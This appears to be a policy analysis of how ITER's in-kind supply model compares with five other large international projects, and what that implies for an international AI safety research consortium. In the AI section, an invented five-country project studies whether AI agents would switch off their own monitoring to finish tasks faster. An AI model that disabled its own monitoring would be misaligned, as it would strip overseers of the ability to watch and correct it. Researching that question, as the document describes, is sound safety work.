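With a single maker, ITER would not have paid for two sets of mock-ups and qualification tests. Neighboring sectors would have had the same tolerances, and countries would not have argued over who had to correct edges that did not meet. Quality checks would also have been easier to standardize. In October 2021, ASN learned that ITER had not adopted the tamper-proof seals it had proposed for tracing X-ray tests of welds, and that its contractors could use different methods instead (ASN, 2021).

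But a single maker would probably have produced misshapen edges too. According to the ITER Organization, all nine sectors deviated to some degree because both makers used the same welding techniques. South Korea's worst known sector was the third it delivered, which gives little support to the idea that a single maker might have corrected its method sooner by measuring the first sector and changing the next.

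It may have mattered more that the makers did not have to join the sectors together, a job ITER gave to a Spanish company, ENSA. A manufacturer that also had to weld the ring would have paid for its own bad edges and had good reason to machine them last, as ITER's engineers now recommend. Even if one country had made all nine sectors, ITER would still have had to combine the contracts for making and assembling the vessel to arrange this.

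A single maker might also have been slower. At its average delivery rate, South Korea would have finished all nine sectors in the early 2030s, though it might have added production lines for a larger order.

Dividing the work cannot explain the cracked pipes, because South Korea supplied all the shields. Using one supplier may have made the damage worse, since every set had the same weakness. A second manufacturer might have attached the pipes differently and given ITER some sound panels to start with.

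## How other projects built from in-kind contributions have fared

Governments have built other large scientific machines partly or mostly from in-kind contributions. None of the five projects compared here ran nearly as late as ITER, although two fell at least seven years behind their plans. This suggests that in-kind contributions alone were not enough to cause ITER's delays.

In a 2015 talk to the American Physical Society, *ITER--Is it a model For International Scientific Cooperation?*, Iotti said such projects need five things: a complete design, strong systems engineering with agreed requirements, an experienced organization, a cost estimate backed by industry, and someone in charge. ITER had lacked many of them. Iotti thought it would have been in far better shape with them, and did not think its governance model was wrong.

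### Five projects beside ITER

ATLAS and CMS are building-sized detectors at CERN, near Geneva. They record particle collisions in the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), a ring-shaped accelerator 27 kilometers around. The European XFEL is an X-ray laser near Hamburg. The European Spallation Source, in Lund, Sweden, will fire protons at a metal target to release neutrons for studying materials. The International Space Station is the largest of the five projects and the only one that is not a laboratory instrument.

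| Project | In-kind share | Who led the design | Central money | How the funders vote | First operation: plan, then outcome | Cost: plan, then outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATLAS | about 80% | Institutes, coordinated from CERN; no dominant funder | Common fund of about 20%; no explicit contingency | By consensus | 2005; ready in 2008, collisions in 2009 | CHF 475 million; about 14% more |
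| LHC | small | CERN | Members' yearly payments, and loans | One vote per member, mostly simple majority | 2005; 2009 | CHF 2.6 billion; roughly 3.7 billion |
| European XFEL | about 50% | Germany, through the DESY laboratory | About half the budget | By share of the company | 2015; 2017 | €1.08 billion; €1.25 billion for a smaller facility |
| European Spallation Source | 30 to 37% | A new central organization; Sweden and Denmark pay 47.5% | Most of the budget | By contribution | 2019; no neutrons by April 2026 | €1.84 billion; final total unclear |
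| Space station | nearly all | United States, through NASA | NASA's own budget | By consensus, with NASA deciding most deadlocks | Complete in 2002; 2011 | US part: $17.4 billion; roughly $30 billion by 2001 |
| ITER | about 90% of components | ITER Organization, without control of the agencies' money | Reserve fund since 2015 | Unanimity on the largest questions | 2016; 2035 | €5 billion; no agreed total |

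ITER and the space station had the largest in-kind shares and the longest delays, but the other four projects do not fit that pattern. ATLAS was about four-fifths in kind and finished much closer to its plan than the spallation source, which is about one-third in kind.

The voting rules explain less than one might expect. The XFEL and the spallation source weight each member's vote by the size of its contribution, so their councils can appoint a director or pass a yearly budget over some members' objections. But both require unanimity to raise the total cost of construction, as ITER does. An abstention does not block the increase if members with 90% of the votes support it.

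### Detectors built by their users

The ATLAS detector is the best evidence that in-kind supply can work without a dominant partner. By early 2008, funding agencies had contributed CHF 229 million toward its shared parts, mainly the magnets, and 56% of this was in kind (ATLAS 2008). Institutes built nearly all the rest of the detector, so roughly 80% of the whole was supplied in kind.

The agencies divided the work on the largest magnet much as ITER's members later divided the work on theirs. French engineers designed it. Germany, Italy and Switzerland supplied the superconducting cable, and Italy wound the coils. Germany and Switzerland also supplied parts of the coil casings, and Spain provided the vacuum vessels.

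Each agency signed a memorandum of understanding with CERN as the host laboratory (CERN, 2002). The memoranda were not legally binding, and there was no treaty. The institutes designed their own parts, but a technical coordination team at CERN controlled how much space each part could take up and how it connected to the parts around it.

ATLAS still ran over budget. In April 2002 its leader, Jenni, asked the agencies for CHF 68 million beyond the original plan of CHF 475 million (*Completion and Pre-Operation Costs for the Initial Staged ATLAS Detector*, 2002). He blamed technical developments since 1995, higher prices from industry and the complexity of the detector. The magnets were the largest item.

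Jenni proposed that all the agencies share the extra cost of common items in proportion to their contributions, and that those building a particular subsystem share its overruns. The United States, which had the largest share, would pay 18% of the total. By 2008 the agencies had committed CHF 31.8 million of the CHF 35.6 million needed for the common items. ITER's members, by contrast, normally bear their own overruns.

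They also moved work between countries when it suited the project. In April 2000, for example, Sweden took over CHF 1 million worth of steel for the vacuum vessels from Spain. ITER's members can do this too, but their packages are far larger, and the governments have more to lose.

Another advantage was that ATLAS could start running with parts missing, whereas ITER needs all nine of its vessel sectors. Jenni's plan left out one layer of the innermost detector and half the layers in one set of particle chambers, among other things. If money ran short, ATLAS could also postpone up to CHF 15 million of computing equipment. That would have cut the rate at which it could accept collision data to as little as 10,000 events a second, below the 25,000 expected from the most important physics. This would have been a serious loss, but the detector would still have worked, and physicists could have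 added the computers later.

The people who built ATLAS also wanted to use it. A bad component would have left the physicist who delivered it, and hundreds of colleagues, with less data to publish. ITER's manufacturers have much less at stake in the finished machine, because their agencies pay them for parts whether or not the reactor reaches its goal.

CMS worked in a similar way and had the same original cost ceiling. Neither collaboration has permanently solved the problem of delay, however. Both are now building major upgrades for a more intense version of the collider, and Nahn (2026), in *HL LHC*, reported in May that both were under strain in schedule and cost. ATLAS had to solve a problem with cracking sensors. A CMS support tube was involved in a shipping incident and then turned out not to meet its specification. Because the same collaborations at the same laboratory are having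 these problems, their earlier success does not prove that the arrangement prevents them.

### Buying centrally at the LHC

The collider itself comes closest to the alternative that ITER's founders rejected. CERN designed it and paid for most of it from its members' cash contributions. Three companies made the 1,232 main magnets to CERN's design, and CERN bought the superconducting cable and supplied it to all three. Like ITER, CERN chose to use several manufacturers, but it controlled the design, the materials and the contracts.

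CERN's Large Hadron Collider was about four years late, and its cost rose by roughly 40%. When the overrun became clear in 2001, CERN cut other research, spread its payments over more years and borrowed money. ITER's Director-General has never controlled enough of the project's money to do the same.

Countries outside CERN's membership supplied some of the Large Hadron Collider in kind. AIP reported in 2008 that the United States had finished its share of the collider and detectors on budget and ahead of schedule. But in March 2007 the internal supports of a magnet designed at Fermilab, near Chicago, broke during a pressure test in the tunnel. Fermilab, CERN and Japan's KEK laboratory worked out a repair that engineers could install without removing the magnets.

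A fault in CERN's own part of the work did more damage. In September 2008, nine days after the first beams, an electrical joint between two magnets failed. CERN had to remove 53 magnets from the tunnel, and the collider stayed shut for 14 months. Responsibility for finding the cause, paying for the repair and checking the other joints was clearer than at ITER, although central control had not prevented an expensive defect.

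### A laser with one dominant partner

The European XFEL's in-kind coordinator, Prat (2012), counted 77 contributions from 21 institutes, with 600 milestones. The laser still opened to researchers in 2017, only two years after the date in DESY's *The European XFEL GmbH*. At first, this looks like a strong counterexample to the idea that dividing a machine among countries makes it late.

The work was divided at least as finely as ITER's. The accelerator needed about 100 modules, each containing eight superconducting cavities. According to European XFEL's *In-kind contributions*, an Italian institute produced half the cavities, a French one supplied the devices that feed power into them, and a Spanish one made the magnets. Another French institute assembled the cavities into strings, and Polish physicists tested the finished modules in Hamburg. Making so many modules gave the institutes many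 chances to correct their methods, whereas ITER needs only nine vessel sectors.

DESY, the German accelerator laboratory next door, coordinated the XFEL project. It wrote the assembly procedures, supervised the work in France and managed installation. It had already built and run a smaller laser with the same technology, as part of an international collaboration that the XFEL's members cite in their treaty.

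DESY was also by far the largest in-kind contributor, providing €447 million of the €604 million total. In-kind contributions from other countries therefore covered about 13% of construction costs. Russia had promised €250 million but supplied parts worth €42 million, and presumably paid most of the rest in cash. The XFEL was in practice a German project with a modest amount of foreign hardware and much more foreign money, so it is weak evidence of what happens when most of a machine comes from partners the central team does not control.

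The European XFEL treaty, printed in the Bundesgesetzblatt's *Bekanntmachung des Übereinkommens über den Bau und Betrieb einer Europäischen Freie-Elektronen-Röntgenlaseranlage* (2014), capped construction costs at €1,082 million in 2005 prices. European XFEL's *Accession Guidelines* put the eventual cost at €1,246 million in the same prices, about 15% more. This figure understates the overrun, because the original sum was meant to pay for five X-ray sources and ten experimental stations, but the facility opened with a plan for three sources and six stations.

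The members had prepared for this by agreeing to start with a smaller version and expand it later, because the governments' promises in the treaty came to about €46 million less than the cap. They also agreed to binding arbitration, so any government can take a dispute to a tribunal and the others must accept its ruling. ITER's members, by contrast, can refuse to go to arbitration.

### A new laboratory in Lund

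The European Spallation Source fell behind schedule even though in-kind contributions made up a modest share of the project. European Spallation Source's *In-Kind Contributions* values them at about €600 million, or 30% of the construction budget. Figures from the European Spallation Source (2024) imply a share of about 37%.

In its statutes, the European Spallation Source (2021) planned to produce its first neutrons in 2019 and reach normal operation in 2026, with 22 instruments and a 5-megawatt beam. According to the European Spallation Source, its council adopted a new plan in December 2021 for 15 instruments and a 2-megawatt beam, with the first outside researchers arriving in late 2027. In April 2026, Fragneto (2026) reported in *European Spallation Source update* that the first beam on the target, which produces the neutrons, was delayed again after a power event and damage to the plug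 that slows and reflects the neutrons.

In-kind supply probably caused some of the trouble. In Science's *European Spallation Source ready to start construction*, the science-policy adviser Peter Tindemans partly attributed the slow start to bargaining over what each country would supply. In November 2025, six years after the first neutrons were planned, Estonia became the first member to deliver everything it had promised for construction, according to European Spallation Source's *Estonia, first country to fully deliver its in-kind contribution to ESS*. Estonia had committed only €4.6 million in 2013 prices, about 0.25% of the construction budget.

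But late contributions do not necessarily delay the first neutrons, because many are instruments, which researchers need only after the source is working. The first instrument was finished in July 2026. It was BIFROST, according to IFE (2026), a Norwegian institute that helped build it. By then, all the in-kind parts of the control system had arrived and were in use (European Spallation Source's *Digital backbone of ESS completes construction*).

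Some of the early cost increases had little to do with in-kind supply. Research Professional News reported that the first phase of operation would cost at least €150 million more than planned, and attributed the increase to the costs of concrete, steel, staff and insurance.

The clearest difference from the XFEL is that Lund had no comparable accelerator laboratory to take charge. The spallation source had to hire its staff, write its procedures and build its machine at the same time, as the ITER Organization did at Cadarache. It has still been delayed even though its members can expel one that seriously breaches its obligations and can take disputes to the EU's Court of Justice, neither of which is possible at ITER.

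### A leader with its own money

The partners in the International Space Station supplied modules, launches and services, which they sometimes traded, and rarely paid one another in cash. Europe, for instance, built two connecting modules for NASA in return for the launch of its own laboratory. But the United States paid for most of the station, and the partners' agreement made NASA responsible for overall management and systems engineering.

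NASA could therefore act when a partner failed to deliver. In the 1990s the Russian government underfunded the module that would house the first crews and keep the station in orbit. NASA paid for another Russian-built module, bought research time from Russia to fund its space agency, and began building a substitute in case the crew module never arrived. The crew module reached orbit in July 2000, more than two years late.

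The station was nevertheless about nine years late, counting from the 1993 plan to finish it in 2002. The largest cause was the loss of the shuttle Columbia in 2003, which stopped assembly for more than three years. NASA's own costs had risen by billions of dollars even before the accident. NASA was a strong enough leader to make up for a partner's missing part, but it could not protect the project from its own mistakes or from the grounding of the shuttle, the only vehicle able to carry the large American, European and Japanese modules.

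### Checking Iotti's conditions

The next table applies Iotti's list to each project as it stood at the start. These judgments are rough and made with hindsight.

| Condition | ATLAS | LHC | XFEL | Spallation source | Space station | ITER |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete design | partly | mostly | mostly | partly | no | no |
| Strong systems engineering | yes | yes | yes | unclear | yes | no |
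| Experienced organization | yes | yes | yes | no | yes | no |
| Cost estimate backed by industry | partly | partly | unclear | unclear | unclear | no |
| Someone in charge | partly | yes | yes | partly | yes | no |

An experienced organization seems to matter most. ATLAS, the LHC and the XFEL could rely on an established laboratory, and they had the shortest delays. The two projects that had to create new organizations, ITER and the spallation source, have taken much longer. The space station is the exception, because it had longer delays even though NASA had decades of experience.

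Cost estimates are the hardest to check. At ATLAS, the agencies had to recalculate the American credit for one large vessel after companies bid in 1998, so the first figure cannot have been based on firm offers. ATLAS (2006) also reports that the original estimates omitted some necessary tasks. Yet the overrun stayed small, perhaps because the collaboration could postpone parts of the detector.

The condition that a project have "someone in charge" is the hardest to reconcile with Iotti's own conclusion. He called ITER "a loose collaboration of competing interests," but the members had chosen to leave the agencies in control of the money. If a project needs someone in charge, the lack of such a person is a flaw in ITER's model as well as in how the members applied it.

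ATLAS's success is a partial defense of Iotti, because the project's leader could not order a funding agency to pay either. The project succeeded through persuasion, shared interests and CERN's help. Formal authority may matter less when everyone wants the same result and the sums are small enough for agencies to find. ITER's members also wanted contracts and manufacturing experience, which they could get even if the reactor was late.

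### Advice from in-kind managers

People who manage in-kind contributions give fairly consistent advice from experience. *Financial model and in-kind contributions* (Arina, 2025) reviews the XFEL, the spallation source and the SKA Observatory, which is building radio telescopes in Australia and South Africa. The review was written for the planned Einstein Telescope, a European gravitational-wave detector. Arina recommends a strong central laboratory that follows each contribution from the first offer to the quality check on delivery, and agreements that state who bears each risk. Members should supply custom-built technology where their institutes want to keep the knowledge, while the central laboratory should buy standard parts from industry. This approach saved the United States money at ITER.

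Zambelli (2022), in *Build on Lessons Learnt on IK Contributions*, drew on a handbook from the spallation source. Its first lesson is to agree early on how the project will deliver, inspect, accept and credit each part. ITER had rules for this too, but they did not stop the early shipment of its third vessel sector. In another talk from the same workshop, Aspinall (2022) warned about less obvious problems, such as how to adjust agreed values for inflation and how to tax staff on loan from abroad.

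This advice comes mostly from the people who ran the systems, and Arina's review also relies on material from managers at the XFEL and the spallation source. They know the practical difficulties well, but they have little reason to ask whether their projects would have done better with cash. None of the three talks measures how much time or money its recommendations would save. Hallonsten, who studies science policy, argues that politicians have held back Europe's shared laboratories by focusing on short-term national interest. If that is right, a cash budget might run into the same problem, because the same governments would have to approve it.

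### How much six projects can show

ATLAS was built from in-kind contributions without delays like ITER's, so in-kind supply does not always lead to such delays. Finding out whether it makes projects later on average would require comparing many projects that are similar in most other ways, and these six are too different from one another.

The XFEL and the CERN detectors needed radiation permits but nothing comparable to ITER's nuclear license. The XFEL was also much smaller, and at 2005 prices the whole project cost about a quarter of the first estimate for building ITER. The CERN and XFEL teams had worked together before, at laboratories that already had staff, workshops and tested procedures. Any of these advantages could explain much of the gap between these projects and ITER, but they tend to occur together, so a comparison of six cases cannot separate their effects.

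The choice of projects also affects the comparison. FAIR, an accelerator under construction in Darmstadt, is much like the XFEL in having an existing host laboratory next door and Germany as its dominant partner. It also relies on in-kind contributions, and it is about a decade late and far over its original budget. If the table included FAIR instead of the XFEL, an experienced host would seem a much less reliable protection against delay.

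## What would carry over to an international AI safety research consortium

No group of governments has built anything like ITER for AI safety research, the study of how to keep AI systems reliable and under human control. Governments already compare tests and fund some research together, and several groups have proposed much larger joint projects. A country that fell behind would do little harm to the others now, because each mostly runs its own projects. ITER's problems could recur if several countries tried to build one system from parts that each country supplied.

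### What governments already share

The main joint body is the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES). Its members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. It began in 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, according to Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI, 2026).

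The members compare their methods for testing advanced AI. Their third joint exercise, after others in November 2024 and February 2025, dealt with AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision. UK AISI lists eight countries and the European Commission as participants, but not the United States. The network's work has also led to NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide to choosing and running automated tests.

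Like ITER's domestic agencies, the institutes answer to their own governments. NIST (2026), the standards agency that houses the American institute, said in February that the institute would continue to "advocate for U.S. interests" in the network, as well as for good measurement. These national loyalties matter less than at ITER, because a country that dislikes the common method can keep using its own.

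The Alignment Project is a shared fund, led by UK AISI, that receives both money and computing. It pays for research on alignment, which means making AI systems act as people intend. At its 2025 launch, the UK government offered grants of up to £1 million, along with up to £5 million of computing credits from Amazon's cloud business, AWS. OpenAI, Microsoft, Australia's AI Safety Institute and others joined later. UK AISI put the total at £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI. The project received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries and announced its first 60 grants.

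UK AISI's scientists also mentor the researchers, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*. The Alignment Project reports that it has awarded the first round's money, but it is unclear whether a second round has opened. Each grant pays for a separate project, so if one project fails, the fund loses that grant and the other projects continue.

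In November 2026 nine governments and nine companies promised a common framework for evaluating the most advanced models, results in a standard format, and a public repository that could hold their testing tools, according to the Dutch government's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026). The signatories include Britain, Canada, France, Japan, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI, but not the United States or China. The declaration contains no budget and does not divide up the work. If the signatories later assign pieces of the framework to different countries, they will face some of the choices that ITER's founders faced.

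Other recent diplomacy has less to do with research. Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, reported in September that 21 countries and the European Commission wanted mandatory tests and possibly a new supervisory body. Britain's proposed "Manchester Compact" would also set guardrails rather than create a joint laboratory. But Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, offered other countries the AI Security Institute's expertise when he called for the compact on 30 November (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). That expertise could become a contribution in kind.

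### Proposals for a joint laboratory

Chatham House, a British policy institute, has pointed out that no single global institution coordinates research on safer AI. Many people who want one call it a "CERN for AI."

Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, promised a CERN for AI in July 2024. The Commission's response is RAISE, a virtual institute that links existing centers across Europe and is built around €107 million of research grants, according to Science|Business' *EU's AI science plan gets mixed reception*. RAISE supports both research on AI and the use of AI in science, so safety is at most part of its work. It was still in its pilot phase in August 2026, according to ERA Portal Austria's *Call for experts for RAISE High-Level Academic Advisory Board is closing soon* (2026).

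Cairne, a confederation of European AI laboratories, objects that none of the Commission's plans follows CERN's model. In Science|Business' *The European Commission is playing with words*, it credits CERN's success partly to a founding treaty, purely public funding, and a council to which each country sends a scientist and a political delegate. ITER also has a treaty and public funding, so those two features are not enough to make a project succeed.

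*Building CERN for AI*, from the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations, describes in detail how an international AI laboratory could work. Its executive director would appoint and dismiss the other directors and run daily operations without political approval. Governments would make major decisions by a weighted supermajority and could suspend or expel a member that deliberately obstructed the work. ITER's treaty includes no power to suspend or expel a member.

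The laboratory would need €30 to 35 billion over its first three years, including about €25 billion for data centers. CFG wants most of the initial money promised in advance, but suggests that host countries could pay for their own computing centers. If hosts supplied all the data centers, 70 to 85% of the budget would be in kind, close to ITER's share. CFG favors making the laboratory an EU joint undertaking. Europe's ITER agency is also one, though under a different treaty, and it still made decisions slowly.

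*What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), by the research organization Forethought, is about building artificial general intelligence, AI that could do nearly all economically useful work more cheaply than people. Such a project would have to divide authority among its members, as a safety research consortium would. Forethought models it on Intelsat, which built the first global network of communications satellites. The United States would hold 52% of the votes, enough to decide most questions alone. The largest decisions, such as releasing a model, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founding members.

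The note is tentative and lists bureaucracy among the main risks. Forethought hopes to limit that risk by giving the other countries a say in only a few decisions. The space station worked similarly, with NASA in charge and paying most of the cost.

Forethought also proposes giving leaders of every founding member access to switches that shut down the project's data centers. ITER's members can stop the reactor's construction by withholding parts, but only as a side effect of how they divided the work. The AI project would create this power on purpose, so that no country could seize the finished system. At ITER a veto only causes delay, but it could be a useful safeguard in a project that might produce something dangerous.

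Countries without the largest AI companies might also act together. *Blueprint for multinational AI development* (2025) argues that they could probably pool enough computing power to build frontier models within a few years, though keeping up would take much more investment. It adds that 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from or work in countries other than the United States and China. That figure overstates the talent available to these countries because it includes people who have since moved to the United States.

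AI proposals contain little about ITER. *Building a democratic global governance of AI*, by Guerreschi, cites it beside Airbus and the International Criminal Court as a success of coalition-building. ITER did form a coalition, but building the machine was harder. *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, by Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, includes ITER only in a list of possible analogies. CFG's chapters on governance, membership and funding do not mention it. Any lesson about in-kind supply for AI research is therefore an inference from ITER's history and does not come from these sources.

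### What countries could give in kind

ITER can give credit for a magnet because engineers can specify it, agree on its value and test it before accepting it. Contributions to AI safety research are harder to specify, value and test, and easier for the contributor to withdraw.

| Contribution | Can members specify it in advance? | Can they value it? | Can they inspect it? | Can the giver withdraw it? |
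|---|---|---|---|---|
| ITER component | Yes, once the design is finished | By agreement, whatever it costs | Yes, though some defects appear later | Only before delivery |
| Computing | Yes: type of chip, hours and dates | At market prices, which change quickly | Yes, by running a trial program | At once, but others can often replace it |
| Staff on loan | The job, but not what the person will discover | By salary, which varies between countries | Partly, through interviews and trial periods | Yes, and the person's knowledge goes too |
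| Access to models | Yes: which model, how much access and for how long | Poorly, since the deepest access has no market price | Partly | At once, often with no substitute |
| Test suites | The format, but not how useful the tests will be | By the cost of writing them | Easy to run, hard to prove they measure the right thing | Not once others have copies |
| Data | The type and amount | Poorly | By checking samples | Permission can end, though copies may remain |

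Computing is the contribution most like a machine part, but its price can change much faster. Suppose a country promises ten million hours of computing over four years, at €2 an hour. If the price halves at once, the country can keep its promise for €10 million instead of €20 million, just as an ITER member that builds a part cheaply keeps the savings. If it had instead promised €20 million of computing at the prices in force on delivery, the consortium would receive twenty million hours. The second kind of promise would be better for a consortium that has to study ever larger models. The value of a contribution can also differ from what the provider spends on it. AWS's £5 million of credits presumably cost it less than £5 million to supply.

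If members earned credit for the salaries of staff they lend, a country with high wages would get more credit for the same work. ITER's unit of account was meant to avoid this problem, and a consortium could avoid it by setting one value for each type of job. It would also need the right to refuse a candidate, or members might use loans to fill posts by nationality, as they did at ITER's headquarters. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes an agreement already made between the British and American institutes on staff exchanges, shared testing capabilities and joint tests.

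Access to models is the hardest contribution to replace. A company might only let researchers send questions to a model, or it might also let them retrain it and study its internal workings. A government usually cannot promise this deeper access unless the company agrees. Researchers may also be unable to check that they are testing the version the company uses. If only one company were willing to give deeper access, its host country would have the kind of hold over the consortium that Russia has over ITER as the sole supplier of the divertor domes.

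Once a member has shared a test suite, the others can copy it at almost no cost and keep using it if that member leaves. But even a test whose software works can become useless if developers train their models on its questions, because high scores may then show only that the models have seen the answers. A consortium that gave full credit on delivery would have no leverage over a member whose tests proved worthless. It could withhold part of the credit until institutes in other countries had reproduced the results. ITER already spreads credit over milestones in this way.

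Data may have to stay in the country that holds it, since records of harmful incidents can contain personal or secret information. Researchers elsewhere would then have to send their programs there to run. That country would supply both the data and the computing, and could cut off both.

### Five countries and a change of plan

Suppose five countries each commit €20 million over three years to find out whether AI agents would switch off their own monitoring to finish a job faster. They could run separate projects and share the results, or each could supply one piece of a common testing system. Both plans assume a single agent working for up to eight hours. After 18 months, companies start using teams of 50 agents that work for days, and the researchers want to study teams instead. These figures are invented.

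If the countries run separate projects, each decides for itself what to do. Countries A, B and C each spend €2 million of their remaining money on simulating teams. Country D is studying the mathematics of monitoring and doesn't need to change its plans. Country E finishes its experiments on single agents, which are now less useful but still worth having. No country has to wait for another or ask it for money.

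The drawback is duplication. A, B and C spend €6 million on three similar simulations when they might have shared one for €3 million. The simulations also use different tasks, so their results are hard to compare. The Paris Peace Forum (2026), which organizes international cooperation projects, wants to align fragmented funding for AI safety research with the questions policymakers most need answered. Some duplication is useful, however, because if three independent simulations give the same answer, that answer is less likely to be due to a mistake in one of them.

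In the common system, the change affects every piece:

| Country | Its piece | What has to change | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Computing | Longer runs with more memory | €1 million |
| B | A simulated office where the agents work | A new version that many agents can use at once | €6 million |
| C | The tasks | New tasks that need teamwork | €2 million |
| D | Software that monitors and scores the agents | A record of messages between agents | €2 million |
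| E | The connection to companies' models | Many copies of a model running together | €1 million |

The change would cost €12 million, or 12% of the whole budget, and B would have to pay half of that. B's government has approved only €20 million. B would benefit from the new system no more than the others would, so its government has little reason to ask parliament for more. ITER's agencies had the same problem with costly design changes.

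C cannot write the new tasks until it knows what B's simulated office will contain, and D cannot record the agents' messages until B settles their format. The other four countries together spend about €2.2 million a month. If half of their work depends on B, waiting wastes about €1.1 million a month, which after five and a half months adds up to more than the €6 million that B lacks.

Meanwhile E wants to finish the system for single agents before anyone changes it. Its minister has promised a working facility by a certain date and would rather open an outdated one than open late.

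### Which remedies would work

A reserve would cover B's bill. If each country had put €2 million of its €20 million into a common fund at the start, the fund could pay the extra costs of B, C and D, and A and E would have to find €1 million each. But this would empty the fund halfway through the project, and AI might well change again before the end. A reserve of 20%, the proportion Bigot wanted at ITER, would be €20 million, enough to pay for the whole change and leave €8 million for the next one.

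B and D would each prefer that the agents' messages use the format their own software already uses, and money would not settle that disagreement. A small central team with the final say over how the pieces connect could choose a format in days. The countries could still design their own pieces, as the institutes that built the ATLAS detector did. CFG also wants engineers who work across its laboratory's research programs. It notes that DARPA, the American defense research agency, spent 7 to 9% of its research budget on such people in 2017. On this project, the same share would be €7 to 9 million, which is a lot to spend on coordination but less than the cost of a nine-month wait for B.

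If four votes out of five were enough, the other members could decide to test teams now despite E's objection. But the vote would not give B the money, so the members would also need the reserve.

Central cash would help if B's programmers could not build the new version even with extra money. If the consortium controlled half of the budget, it could hire another team. If nearly everything came in kind, B would keep its unspent money, and the director could only ask the other governments for more.

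ITER's experience with staffing quotas also applies here. If each country could fill one senior post, country B's nominee might be in charge of simulations and want to protect B's design. Hiring on merit would not remove every national loyalty, but it would let the director appoint someone who had built such a system before.

Unlike a half-finished vacuum vessel sector, software is easy to copy, so the countries would also have a remedy that ITER's members lack. Their agreement could require B to hand over its latest code every month and let the others change it. Another team could then continue from B's version after some time learning how the code worked, so B could not hold up the project for long. The consortium could also replace A's computing if it had the cash to rent some.

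None of these remedies would help if the companies refused to let teams of agents run for days through E's connection. The risk of repeating ITER's delays is therefore greatest for pieces that must fit with others and that nobody else can copy or buy.

The countries could also run separate projects with a common format for tasks and results. This would have made the findings of A, B and C easier to compare, and no country would have had to wait for B. The testing network and the Paris signatories are closer to this arrangement than to a common system. Separate projects would not be enough for research that needs one large facility, such as a secure data center where outsiders can study a company's most advanced model.

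### Where the comparison is weakest

Research does not have a fixed design as a reactor does. Scientists often change direction because of what they find, and a consortium that held them to a specification could waste money on questions that no longer mattered. Iotti's condition that a shared project should begin with a complete design therefore makes sense for a testing facility but not for most research. The lack of a fixed design also strengthens the case against in-kind contributions. ITER's members ran into trouble partly because they divided and valued the work before they had finished the design. When nobody can know in advance what the work will be, cash is safer because the consortium can redirect it. Grants for separate projects also suit this kind of research well.

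ITER offers even fewer lessons about the power of private companies. Its members can pay manufacturers to make what the reactor needs, but the companies with the most advanced AI models do not depend on a research consortium for their income. These companies could also work with one another directly. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) proposes measures such as joint safety testing, and argues that direct ties allow binding commitments and a closer exchange of expertise than an industry forum does.

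Governments could make access a legal duty, or offer money and computing in return for it. The Paris signatories' companies agreed to support independent evaluation only "where appropriate," which leaves much of the decision to the companies. Company funding also creates a conflict of interest. OpenAI provided about a fifth of the Alignment Project's £27 million, and some of the research may lead to criticism of OpenAI's models. Cairne's condition that funding be purely public would avoid this conflict, but the fund would be smaller.

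The speed of AI makes ITER's slow decisions a stronger warning in some ways. A reactor part is still useful if it arrives three years late, but a test delayed that long may be for a kind of model that nobody uses any more. A dispute that had to wait six months for the next meeting of a council like ITER's might outlast the model it was about. Setting up a new institution also takes time: RAISE was still a pilot 25 months after von der Leyen's promise. These delays favor short grants and existing institutes over a new treaty organization. But some research needs steady support for a decade, and researchers are unlikely to leave secure jobs for a body that might lose its budget next year.

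Access to the project's intellectual property is one of the main benefits ITER's members get from sharing the work, and secrecy could take that benefit away from members of an AI consortium. The consortium might have to withhold tests to keep developers from training models on them, or hide findings that would help someone build a weapon. The Paris signatories promised to publish only their non-sensitive results. CFG would divide its laboratory into two security levels and reserve the higher one for trusted full members. That would protect secrets, but members with less access would learn less and might want to pay less.

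Some subjects are easier to share than others. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) suggests that rivals might work together on shared protocols and on ways to verify what AI developers are doing. Even on these subjects, countries that do not trust one another may prefer to build and check their own tools, and the independence would then be worth the extra cost.

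The most serious objection to avoiding ITER's terms is that governments might refuse any others, just as ITER's founders rejected central purchasing. AI projects already show similar pressures. RAISE spreads its work across Europe, CFG would place computing centers in several countries, and Forethought would divide data centers among its founding members.

The Alignment Project is some evidence against this objection, because governments and companies gave it money without each getting a laboratory at home. But the project's £27 million is about a thousandth of what CFG wants for its first three years. A government that will give a few million pounds to a fund run from London may still insist on national contracts when its share is a billion. It might accept a compromise in which it builds its own data center but gives the consortium cash for staff and a reserve, and lets it control how the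 centers connect. ITER's members made a similar concession when they created their reserve fund.
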